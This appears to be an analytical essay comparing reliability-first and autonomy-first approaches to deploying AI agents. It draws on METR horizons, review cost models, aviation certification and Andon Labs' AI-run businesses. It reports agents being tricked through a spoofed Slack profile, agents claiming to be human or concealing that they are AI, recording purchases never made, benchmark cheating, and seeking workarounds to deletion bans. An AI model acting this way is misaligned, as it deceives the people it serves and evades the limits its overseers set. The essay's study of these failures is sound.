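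Extending the curves to 99% is mostly guesswork. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but according to Ord, Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. For the agent with a five-hour horizon, a shape parameter of 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes under a constant failure rate. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". Even the 50% values are rough for the newest models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how the evaluation treats the model's cheating.

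METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled about equally fast. If so, high reliability would arrive after a delay. Assuming a doubling every seven months, Ord calculated in 2025 that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon, with two more years for each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier plot. At that pace, the delay shrinks to about two years, plus a little over one year per additional nine. Both estimates are probably too low because they assume a constant failure rate.

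OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. If doubling a task's length squared the success rate, the second figure would be about 21%. The actual decline is smaller, although the longer tasks may be of a different kind. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

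Naam uses company data of this sort to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is imprecise because he adjusted it upward for unclear requests and faulty tools, but both are far below the 4 hours on METR's chart. METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, whereas an employee's request often isn't self-contained and has no such test.

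METR began to address this in November 2026, when it updated its evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

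### When human review pays

Alenezi remarks that a 94% success rate may be acceptable in one setting and unusable in another. A simple model shows why. Human review saves money when

(failure rate) × (share of failures caught) × (loss per failure) > cost of one review

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the refund agent gets 5% of claims wrong, an employee catches 80% of those mistakes, each uncaught mistake costs the shop $200, and each review costs $5. A review then prevents $8 of losses on average, which is more than it costs. If the failure rate falls to 2%, a review prevents only $3.20 of losses, and the shop loses money by checking. The break-even failure rate is about 3.1%. If each uncaught mistake costs $10,000 instead, the break-even rate is about 0.06%.

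The required reliability therefore depends on the action as much as on the agent. Kanwat's database agent asks a person to confirm destructive commands, since mistakes there would cause the largest losses. The shop could likewise review only large refunds.

The share of failures the reviewer catches matters too. If a bored employee catches 30% of mistakes instead of 80%, a review saves only $3 at the original 5% failure rate. Under the model, the review is then no longer worth doing, even though the agent has not improved. Finding a better reviewer or a faster way to check might make more sense than dropping the review.

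The loss per failure is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose 99 mistakes in 100 cost $10 and the other costs $20,000. The average is about $210, so review pays at a 5% failure rate. But until the expensive mistake happens, the shop will have recorded an average loss of only $10, and review will look like a waste of money. The records may also omit losses that fall on other people, such as a customer whose valid claim the agent refused.

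### How many clean runs are enough?

A deployer also has to show that the failure rate is as low as the calculation requires. If an agent fails at rate f and its runs are independent, it completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for f gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with n runs without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

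Twenty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. A company needs about 3,000 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. One failure raises that to about 4,700 runs. If the developer then changes the agent to fix the fault, the old runs are weaker evidence about the new version, and the count should arguably start again.

In the refund example, the shop would need about 100 clean runs to justify dropping review when a mistake costs $200, and about 4,800 when it costs $10,000. A shop with 400 refunds a day could collect 4,800 runs in 12 days. If each run took a person four hours to check, the same number would take 19,200 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

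Published tests are much too small for this purpose. A perfect score on all 130 runs of the Princeton group's airline test would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 2.3% if the runs were independent, but repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If repeats always agreed, the airline test would provide only 26 separate observations, one per task, and the upper bound would be about 11%. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to distinguish his curve from METR's where failure rates are around 0.01%.

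A run also counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. If reviewers catch 80% of mistakes, 3,000 apparently clean runs show a failure rate below 0.125%, not 0.1%. The rule bounds only the failure rate, not how bad a failure could be.

Finally, the runs have to involve the same model, tools and mix of cases as real use. The shop could collect its 3,000 runs while an employee still approves every draft, before the agent has access to the account. But dishonest customers may submit more false claims once they learn that no employee reads them.

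## What is the case for securing reliability first?

Putting reliability first means, for example, that a shop waits for thousands of error-free runs before it lets its agent pay customers unsupervised. The Princeton group that measured agents' reliability makes the most detailed argument for waiting, and others come from engineering, business and ethics. These arguments don't all support the same rule. Some apply only where mistakes have serious consequences, and the most restrictive position, that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, is not really about which should come first.

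### Errors that nobody catches

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between agents that assist a person and agents that automate a task. When a coding assistant suggests a change, a programmer reads it before it takes effect. When a chatbot answers customers or an agent runs a workflow unattended, its output takes effect directly. They think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest could be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable as an autonomous system. If such an agent handled 400 refunds a day, it would make 40 mistakes. An employee who caught 80% of them would let eight reach customers, but without that employee all 40 would.

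Their argument is roughly this:

1. If nobody reviews an agent's output, its errors take effect.
2. Current agents fail too often and too unpredictably for a deployer to accept those errors.
3. A deployer should therefore require evidence of reliability before it removes the review.

For this reason, they propose that agents reach minimum scores before leaving a trial environment, and that the requirements rise with the agent's autonomy. The paper says only that an organisation "could" set such thresholds, but Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a page of the group's dashboard, says that organisations should require reliability certification before deployment. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which members of the group sent to a US government standards body, adds that a chatbot handling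 financial transactions needs higher scores than an internal research assistant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) endorses the same principle, that autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default".

Both premises have exceptions. An error is not final if someone can undo it, and the Princeton filing calls rollback mechanisms especially critical where no person checks the work. Also, not every deployer needs to worry about a 10% failure rate. If an agent sorting complaints into folders misfiles one in ten, an employee can move them later. The argument is strongest for actions like refunds, where mistakes cost money and are hard to reverse.

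Under Rabanser and colleagues' distinction, a company that delays autonomy can still use the agent as an assistant while it gathers evidence, so it loses only what it spends on review. If each review costs $5, the shop can check 3,000 refunds for $15,000 in about eight days. This is a reply to the objection that waiting forgoes the benefits of autonomy, but it is much weaker for long tasks, where checking thousands of runs could take years. The Singapore document itself accepts that people cannot approve every action as agents' chains of actions get longer.

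Review also limits how reliable the whole process can be. *READY or Not* (2026) models a deployment in which the agent settles some cases alone and a person handles the rest:

overall success rate = c × s + (1 − c) × h

The overall success rate is cs + (1 − c)h, where c is the share of cases the agent keeps, s is its success rate on them, and h is the success rate on the cases that go to a person. The study tested 16 systems on 750 cases and assumed that h was 90%. Every system did worse than 90% on the cases it kept, however few it kept, so no division of the work could raise the overall rate above 90%. If an agent succeeds on 80% of the cases it keeps, a company that wants 85% overall must send half of all cases to a person, one that wants 88% must send four fifths, and one that wants 95% cannot reach it.

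The 90% is an assumption, not measured from real reviewers. Still, a shop that demands 99% accuracy from its agent should probably first find out how often its own employees are right. If they get 5% of refunds wrong, the shop keeps a less accurate process while it waits for a 99% agent.

### Thresholds and how they fail

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a working version of such a threshold. The software allows deployment if the agent passes at least 95% of a set of simulated cases, requires approval from an authorised person if it passes between 80% and 95%, and blocks deployment below 80%. The check runs in the underlying infrastructure so that the application's code cannot bypass it.

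A 95% success rate may be too low for refunds. When each mistake cost $200, human review still paid for itself at a 5% failure rate. However, the simulated cases could be harder than real ones, so the agent might do better in use than in the test.

Critics of reliability-first object that tests don't reproduce real use and could be easier. The best reply is to run the trial on real work, as the shop does when an employee approves the agent's drafts. Rabanser and colleagues advise deployers to build evaluations from their own data. Even then, customers may behave differently once the agent acts alone.

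A statistical guarantee doesn't solve this problem either. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), the tester asks the agent each question several times, for example ten, and a person checks its most frequent answer on 50 to 100 questions. The method then gives a single reliability level, with a guarantee that holds for any distribution of the data. But the technique behind it, conformal prediction, assumes that future questions come from the same source as the checked ones, and a new kind of fraud would break that assumption.

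Rabanser and colleagues accept that no test before release is enough, and they also want monitoring, incident reports and regular retesting. This is compatible with reliability-first, which requires evidence before autonomy but lets a company keep learning afterwards.

The paper also warns that developers can game the scores. A company that set minimums only for consistency and safety, the two the paper mentions, might approve an agent that refuses every claim, so it needs a minimum for accuracy too.

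A developer can game a reliability test without being dishonest. Suppose an agent must get at least 19 of 20 test cases right to pass, and its true success rate is 85%. It has about an 18% chance of passing. If its developer can submit it up to five times, with new cases each time, the chance that it passes at least once is about 62%. A larger test and a limit on attempts would help. With 200 cases and the same 95% threshold, the agent would almost always fail.

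A related worry is that companies will use a good score to justify releasing an agent too early. Rabanser and colleagues reply that reliability is necessary for deployment but not sufficient. That is the right way to read a score, but a company that wants an excuse for an early release can ignore it. Even so, a weak threshold seems worse than no threshold only if it leads people to drop other precautions.

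### Certification before service

Rabanser and colleagues also draw an analogy with industries in which failures can kill people. These industries require evidence that a system is reliable before it enters service. Agents that act alone on consequential tasks can also do serious harm, so their deployers should have to provide similar evidence.

The paper cites aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. It also says that SIL 4, the highest level of the IEC 61508 standard for industrial safety equipment, requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. That figure is a little too strict, since SIL 4 covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 for equipment that acts only on demand.

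The aviation target comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on the safety of airliner systems, makes the permitted probability depend on the severity of the failure:

| Severity | Example of the effect on people | Permitted average probability per flight hour, by order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
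| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in a billion |

These limits apply to each type of failure separately. If every task took an hour and every failure were catastrophic, even an agent with 99.999% reliability, the highest level the Princeton group suggests for high-stakes work, would fail 10,000 times as often as the FAA allows. Most agent failures are much milder, which is a good reason to copy the FAA's sliding scale rather than its strictest limit.

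Aviation engineers show that an aircraft meets its safety targets by combining the failure rates of parts they can test. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. To show that the aircraft meets its targets from flight hours alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a catastrophe (by the rule of three), or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft in constant flight. The FAA considers numbers alone insufficient. It also expects engineering judgement and requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can be catastrophic.

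Redundancy of this kind is hard to achieve with agents. The shop could run two copies of its agent and pay only when they agree, but both would misread the same voucher order. The rule about single failures transfers better. The shop can assume that the agent will at some point make the worst payment its tools allow, and cap the tools so that the shop can afford that payment. It would then rely more on the limits on what the agent is authorised to do than on the agent's good behaviour. If so, the aviation example supports making the whole system safe before it enters service, which a company could sometimes do even with an unreliable agent inside it.

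A bigger problem for the analogy is that developers update language models frequently, whereas an FAA approval covers an aircraft built to an approved design and operated and maintained by approved procedures. The Princeton filing warns that each update can make an agent more or less reliable, so it recommends retesting at regular intervals. The refund shop could do that, because it can repeat a trial of 3,000 claims in about a week. A company whose agent does day-long tasks might still be testing one model when the next is released.

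Agents' tasks are also less predictable than a flight, which is partly why Rabanser and colleagues had no formal definition of reliability to apply. They point out that software engineers counted defects long before they had mature theories of reliability, so measurement can start now. Deployers can also make the tasks more predictable by giving the agent a narrower job. The analogy with certification is reasonable for an agent that handles refunds under 50 dollars, but rather strained for one that can browse the web and run any program.

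A further objection is that an agent can be consistent and still pursue the wrong aim. Aviation has a similar problem, since a system may do exactly what a mistaken specification requires. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a planned search for errors in requirements, design and implementation. A language model gets much of its behaviour from training, so it has no complete specification to check for errors.

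A supervised trial would quickly expose a refund agent that rejected every valid claim, but it might miss a wrong aim that affects an agent's behaviour only in rare situations or after the review stops. Rabanser and colleagues present reliability tests as a complement to oversight and monitoring for this sort of reason. A good reliability record therefore can't justify full trust in an agent. This limit doesn't favour granting autonomy early either, because skipping the tests wouldn't make an agent with a wrong aim any safer.

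### How rare failures limit the number of users

In *It's time to be right* (2026), Marc Brooker of Amazon Web Services expects defect rates to limit the commercial opportunity for agents more than capability does. He sorts agents by how often they fail and how serious the failures are.

If failures are frequent and serious, almost nobody will use the agent. If they are frequent but minor, people will use it for work where sloppy output is acceptable, such as summarising an email about a football league or writing a one-off script. If they are rare but serious, mostly experts can benefit, because finding and repairing the damage can take more understanding than building the software did. An agent is suitable for everyone only if its failures are both rare and minor.

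Brooker wants developers to pay more attention to an agent's worst results, and he wants benchmarks to record how severe a failure is. He objects to pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, because the other nine may be wrong in ways that are consequential and hard to notice. In a small example from his own experience, his preferred agent needed five tries to draw a particular statistical curve and kept telling him that he was wrong.

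This argument rests on experience, not data, and Brooker's employer sells tools that constrain agents. It still seems plausible, because a customer who loses money to an agent won't care that it performs well on average.

However, Brooker's argument shows only that reliability is valuable, not that it must come first. An advocate of autonomy-first could accept the argument and add that releasing an agent is the fastest way to find its defects. The argument supports reliability-first only if early failures drive users away or do damage that later improvements can't repair. That is likely where failures are serious, but Brooker himself sees a large market for imperfect agents where failures are trivial, so his argument leaves room for autonomy-first in those cases.

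### People who never accepted the risk

A shop can gamble with its own money, but its agent's mistakes also affect other people. This suggests a moral argument:

1. An unsupervised agent can harm people who did not choose to use it.
2. A deployer's willingness to take a risk does not entitle it to impose a substantial risk on others.
3. So before the agent acts alone, the deployer should show that the risk to others is low.

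*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) supports the first premise with an example. An agent with access to someone's phone conversations and social media could publish intimate information without the consent of the other people involved. In its guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to consider risks to people outside the aircraft, such as ground crew and mechanics, which reflects something like the second premise.

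The risk must be "substantial" for this argument to hold, because every driver imposes some risk on pedestrians, and human employees also refuse valid refunds and leak private data. A fairer test than harmlessness is whether an agent would put outsiders at more risk than the current process does.

Compensation is enough only when the victim notices the harm, can prove it and can be made whole with money. Companies do have to pay for some of their agents' errors. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that ordered Air Canada to pay damages for its chatbot's wrong advice. But a customer whose valid claim an agent refuses may never learn that it was valid, and no payment makes leaked conversations private again. The case for evidence of reliability before release is stronger for harms like these, and it doesn't depend on whether early release would be profitable.

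### Why a ban on full autonomy is not a claim about order

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, go further than any of this. Their argument has three steps:

1. The more control people cede to an agent, the more risks arise.
2. A fully autonomous agent could override human control, and it has no clear benefit that would justify the danger.
3. Nobody should therefore develop fully autonomous agents.

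"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues for semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. It cites as a warning a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

To support the first step, they collected descriptions of agents from research, surveys, news and marketing, and judged how greater autonomy affects 14 values. They concluded that it increases the risks to privacy, security and safety, and brings both benefits and risks for efficiency and assistance. These conclusions are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and don't show how fast risk rises with autonomy or whether better agents could offset it.

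Part of Mitchell and colleagues' case depends on reliability. They argue that greater autonomy amplifies a model's inaccuracy and inconsistency, and those risks would shrink if models improved. But their conclusion does not depend on reliability. Some people hope that human-level AI would help with climate change or hunger, and they reply that people should keep some control even then. Under a reliability-first approach, an agent can eventually meet the condition for independence, whereas on Mitchell and colleagues' view no later test result would be enough.

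According to *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), O'Connell supports a ban on autonomous weapons especially because nobody knows how to make them reliably safe. Evidence that they can be made reliably safe could weaken that reason. Riesen defends fully autonomous weapons that can reliably obey the laws of war, which makes reliability a condition of autonomy. The paper objects that he does not explain how anyone would verify that reliability.

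The ban also covers fewer agents than it seems to. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. A refund agent that pays every claim without review, but uses only the tools its programmer gave it, is one level below that on their scale. Feng and colleagues would put the same agent at their highest level of autonomy, because the employee only observes. A shop that accepts the ban therefore still has to decide how reliable its agent must be before letting it pay customers without review.

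## What is the case for granting autonomy first?

Advocates of autonomy-first think it matters more to know how an agent behaves on its own than how well it works under supervision, and that the only way to find out is to let it run. If an employee approves every refund, for example, a shop learns how well its agent drafts refunds, but not how the agent would behave if it controlled the account alone for a month. Advocates also argue that human review protects people less than it seems to, that tight restrictions make agents less useful, and that developers and the public both need early experience of independent agents. Andon Labs has tried this approach more publicly than most companies, by putting AI agents in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café.

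### Failures that take weeks to appear

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake about once in 1,000 hours of work. An eight-hour test has less than a 1% chance of revealing it, while a month of continuous running has about an even chance. If the mistake is equally likely at any hour, 90 short tests would be as likely to reveal it as the month. But short tests will never reveal a problem that takes weeks to build up, such as a memory that slowly fills with errors.

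Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a problem of this kind. In one office, two agents ran a vending business day to day under a third that acted as chief executive. The agents' messages to each other grew increasingly grandiose, with words like "empire" and "nuclear". Once, when customers wanted refunds and Andon's staff were slow to respond, the chief executive agent filled its reasoning with declarations of an apocalypse and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. Andon thinks the style builds up as models respond to their own and each other's language. In extreme cases the agents stopped using their tools efficiently. A one-day test of a single agent would probably have missed the problem.

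A failure to act can also take weeks to show. At Andon's shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna managed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it had written. Approving each action in advance would not have helped, because Luna wasn't proposing any actions for a reviewer to check.

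Other failures occur only when people try to cause them. Customers at the AI and technology companies that hosted the vending machines often tried to trick the agents several times a day. On Slack, the chat program through which the agents took orders, some customers created a profile identical to an Andon employee's and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. This worked because the software showed the agent only a user's name. A tester could have checked for this problem in minutes, but would have had to think of it first.

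These examples make a good case for using agents on real tasks early, which is not quite the same as giving them autonomy early. A person still had to complete each purchase, so no MacBook order went through. Andon found the flaw with human review in place, and the refund shop could do the same in a supervised trial.

The argument favours autonomy-first only if some failures stay hidden until the review ends. Some probably do, because when a reviewer stops a mistake, the agent has no consequences to mishandle. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account of Mona, the agent running its café. When Mona made a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. If a person had blocked the original orders, nobody would have learned how badly Mona handled its errors.

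### The vending machines

By August 2025, Andon had installed seven vending machines, which had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. Its agents ran on six language models and chose the stock, prices and suppliers. None made a meaningful profit, "despite regular intervention" by staff, and Andon concluded that they were clearly not ready to manage a business on their own.

The worst trouble came from an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which ran a "Happy Hour" promotion selling $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for 1,000 of these credits, the agent gave him $50,000 in credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own count, the agent had received $40 of revenue for promised goods that would cost about $493,000, roughly 35 times everything the seven machines had sold. After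 someone questioned whether this was viable, the agent asked Andon for guidance and eventually cancelled Happy Hour orders.

Advocates of granting autonomy first could cite this as a spectacular failure that cost very little. But the cost was low partly because the agent could not complete a purchase without a person, and probably also because the customers were mostly playing. Customers of an ordinary shop might try to hold the shop to its agent's promises, as Air Canada's customer did.

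The vending machines began with Project Vend, a partnership in which Anthropic let an agent called Claudius run one at its San Francisco headquarters. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the early results, in which Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into steep discounts.

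Andon co-founder Lukas Petersson says the project then improved a great deal. He told a conference in June 2026 that after six months the machine was doing so well that it became "a bit boring" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). A year on, he doubted that humans could do much better. The article gives no profit figures to support this.

Another machine did much worse at around the six-month mark. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* recalls that word spread in December 2025 of a machine Andon had set up at the *Wall Street Journal*, also run by Claude. Reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic's employees may have grown tired of tricking their machine, while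 the reporters had just started. If so, an agent's good record with one group of customers is weak evidence of how it will do with another.

### A shop and a café

Andon opened the San Francisco shop in April 2026. Observer reports that the company gave Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Learning this way was no longer especially cheap, since the three-year lease costs $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in all.

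bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes Luna's first weeks. It found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them. It interviewed job applicants without always telling them that it was an AI. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for the busy weekend hours, though it changed the schedule after a discussion with the team. The shop had lost about $13,000 by then. Luna estimated that it needed about $500 a day to break even, half of which would go on rent.

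The shop does not seem to have recovered. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed the news site SFGATE's account of a visit, under a headline that described the store as having no customers and losing money quickly.

The Stockholm café also opened in April, with Mona running on Google's Gemini. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

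The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,660) in its first two weeks, or about $330 a day, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that less than $5,000 of the original budget remained. By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many days, running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more. Many of the early customers probably came out of curiosity.

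But losing money is weak evidence that an agent is unreliable. Many human managers might also fail in a small shop with that rent, and Andon had no similar shop under a human manager for comparison. The eggs are stronger evidence, because almost any barista would have spotted the mistake before ordering.

There are some signs of progress. Before the June conference, about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break an Andon agent called Vendo, which was buying supplies for the event. Vendo refused requests for guns and marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead. An earlier agent had been fooled by a copied Slack profile. But Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before. Petersson admitted that an agent gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred requests at once.

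On the autonomy-first view, agents should become more reliable because their developers learn from failures, but Andon's record can't isolate that effect. Andon did change its Slack software, which originally identified users only by name. Vendo may have resisted the forged letter because Andon had learned a similar lesson, or because Vendo ran on a better underlying model that Andon would have had anyway.

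### How autonomous were these agents?

Petersson told the conference that Andon's agents run businesses with no human decision-maker. blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company as saying it let Luna "do whatever it wanted" with the shop. The details suggest that the agents are less independent than these statements imply.

| Business | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Vending machines, 2025 | Chose stock, prices and suppliers; dealt with customers | Completed purchases, stopped at least one email, handled refunds, restocked, and intervened regularly |
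| San Francisco shop, 2026 | Chose goods, prices and shifts; found contractors; interviewed applicants | Employed the workers, arranged pay for cancelled shifts, and reviewed and carried out a dismissal |
| Stockholm café, 2026 | Ordered supplies, hired staff, applied for permits, emailed suppliers | Served customers and pointed out mistakes |

People contributed to the dismissal at several points, though headlines attributed it to the agent. Goryachev, a commentator who draws on Andon's post, explains that a staff member asked Luna to search its memory for its guidelines and then to reconsider whether the employee who had been late was the right fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon said of the case, "we had to remind her to act". An employee told Pirate Wires that his manager was "a damn near non-entity".

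*On Running a Real Business*, a page published under Luna's name, gives a different account. It lists decisions that no human approved in advance: orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to employees' schedules. This is plausible for such small matters, though an agent's description of its own independence is not strong evidence. The page also claims that Luna owns the outcomes, which is wrong in the sense that matters most to a creditor or an employee, because Andon signed the lease and employs the staff.

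On Feng and colleagues' scale, the vending agents were at level 4 when they bought things, since a person had to approve each purchase. Mona was close to level 5 when it ordered supplies. Luna was nearer level 1 in the dismissal, because it acted when a person asked it to. So "autonomous" doesn't describe any of these businesses well as a whole.

The help the agents received makes the results harder for either side to use. They lost money even with it, so fully unsupervised agents would probably have done worse. But Andon can fairly say that it never ran the reckless experiment its slogans suggest.

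Andon's agents gained independence over time. In 2025, the company said it would keep a person involved in high-stakes actions until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand attempts to trick them. A year later, its agents could buy supplies such as napkins without approval, but these purchases were low-stakes, and people still reviewed the dismissal.

### Does human review wear out?

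Andon calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage", meaning that people cannot be relied on to keep checking a busy agent. Its alternative is AI control, a set of techniques for limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it misbehaves. Y Combinator says the company is testing these techniques in its own businesses.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, makes a similar case in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compares reviewers to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day. After weeks of false alarms, they become less disciplined and eventually miss a real emergency. He expects people who approve an agent's actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one.

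Brandwine relies on an analogy and his experience, and doesn't measure how fast reviewers decline. But there is reason to expect the problem to get worse as agents improve. If the refund agent handles 400 claims a day and gets 5% wrong, its reviewer sees up to 20 mistakes a day. If it gets only 0.1% wrong, it makes one mistake every two and a half days on average, and the reviewer has to stay alert through about 1,000 correct refunds to catch it.

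This is a problem for reliability-first, which depends on reviewers to show that an agent is ready. If an employee's catch rate has fallen to 30%, the shop can conclude from 3,000 apparently clean refunds only that the failure rate is below about 0.33%, not 0.1%. The shop could at least measure the catch rate by slipping known mistakes into the queue and counting how many the employee catches.

But an employee who catches only 30% of mistakes still prevents those mistakes. Removing the employee improves safety only if the review makes people careless elsewhere, for instance if the shop gives the agent a higher payment limit because it assumes someone is checking.

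Andon's experience counts against the strong version of its slogan. In 2025, human review stopped an agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms for a vending business, and it stopped the $5 MacBooks. At the time, the company's network was small enough for staff to review almost every customer interaction. They could not read everything the agents wrote to each other or to themselves, so Andon had other language models check for problems. Those models were given only short stretches of messages and often could not tell whether an agent was telling the truth.

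Amazon's alternative relies more on limits than on reviewers. It prohibits some destructive actions outright, sets maximum permissions for each agent, and narrows them further for each task. Every agent has its own identity in the logs, and the person who deployed it remains responsible for what it does. Someone who favours putting reliability first could accept all of this, because it restricts what an agent is authorised to do without assuming that the agent is dependable.

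Amazon also still uses human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that after a series of incidents, the company added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes to its software. Amazon blamed one incident on an engineer who followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. That incident supports Brandwine's doubts, because a person was involved and the mistake still got through.

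Osmani's *Own the Outer Loop* suggests moving people away from individual approvals, because agents can produce more than anyone can review. People would instead set the constraints, check samples and keep an audit trail. Suppose the shop checks a random 40 of its 400 daily refunds and the agent gets 1% wrong. Accurate checks would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one mistake within a week, but about 90% of the mistakes would still reach customers. Sampling can therefore monitor an agent's reliability without reviewing every refund, but it gives any particular customer little protection.

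### What tight restrictions cost

A developer can also limit an agent so much that it loses most of its value. In *The autonomy paradox*, Cauri Jaye describes a project in which an engineer listed in a table the tools, memories and information each agent could use. Users kept asking for things the table did not allow for, so the team kept changing it. A table for ten agents and 30 tools has 300 entries, and each new tool adds ten more.

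Jaye's team let the agents choose their own tools instead. To stop the agents from calling each other endlessly, the team instructed them to avoid circular references and give up after three failed attempts. When an agent found an empty database, it tried three times and stopped. The agents could also search records of past interactions, so they could learn, for example, that a user who asked for "experts" wanted connections. Jaye says users no longer had to keep rephrasing such requests.

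He keeps some guardrails, including logs, tests, and agents that criticise their own output. But he wants developers to respond to mistakes with better prompts before they add more permission checks.

This is one builder's experience, with no error figures from before and after, and it conflicts with the experience of Tom Bedor, who moved Elroy's memory decisions out of the prompt and into code. Brandwine's experience partly supports each of them. He finds that an agent told it lacks permission to delete a database will look for another way to delete it, and that explaining the danger works much better. But Amazon also keeps fixed prohibitions, presumably because an explanation can fail.

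The two builders also work in settings where mistakes are fairly easy to recover from. Jaye's agents talk to users, do research and write documents. If one searches the wrong database, it can search another, but a refund agent that picks the wrong payment tool may already have sent the money. It seems reasonable to let an agent choose freely what to read but give it much less choice about what to change.

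Jaye's argument is also mostly about how to build an agent, so it gives only indirect support to granting an agent authority early. It does show that restrictions have drawbacks. A $50 cap on refunds probably takes away little of the shop's flexibility, but a script that allows only full refunds or refusals would prevent the agent from handling a half-damaged order properly.

### Learning in public

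The fourth argument is that granting autonomy early helps society learn about agents and adapt to them. OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing gradually more capable systems so that the company can learn from real use and society has time to adapt. Andon applies the same idea to businesses run by agents, hoping to expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm. Its founders believe such businesses are coming regardless, and say they would "rather be the ones running it first while monitoring every interaction".

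Something like this has happened on a small scale. According to Petersson, the café passed an inspection by Swedish labour authorities. The San Francisco shop raised the question of whether an AI must identify itself in a job interview. Andon also published the story of the late employee, although it made Luna look forgetful. Outsiders would have learned none of this if the agents had been tested privately.

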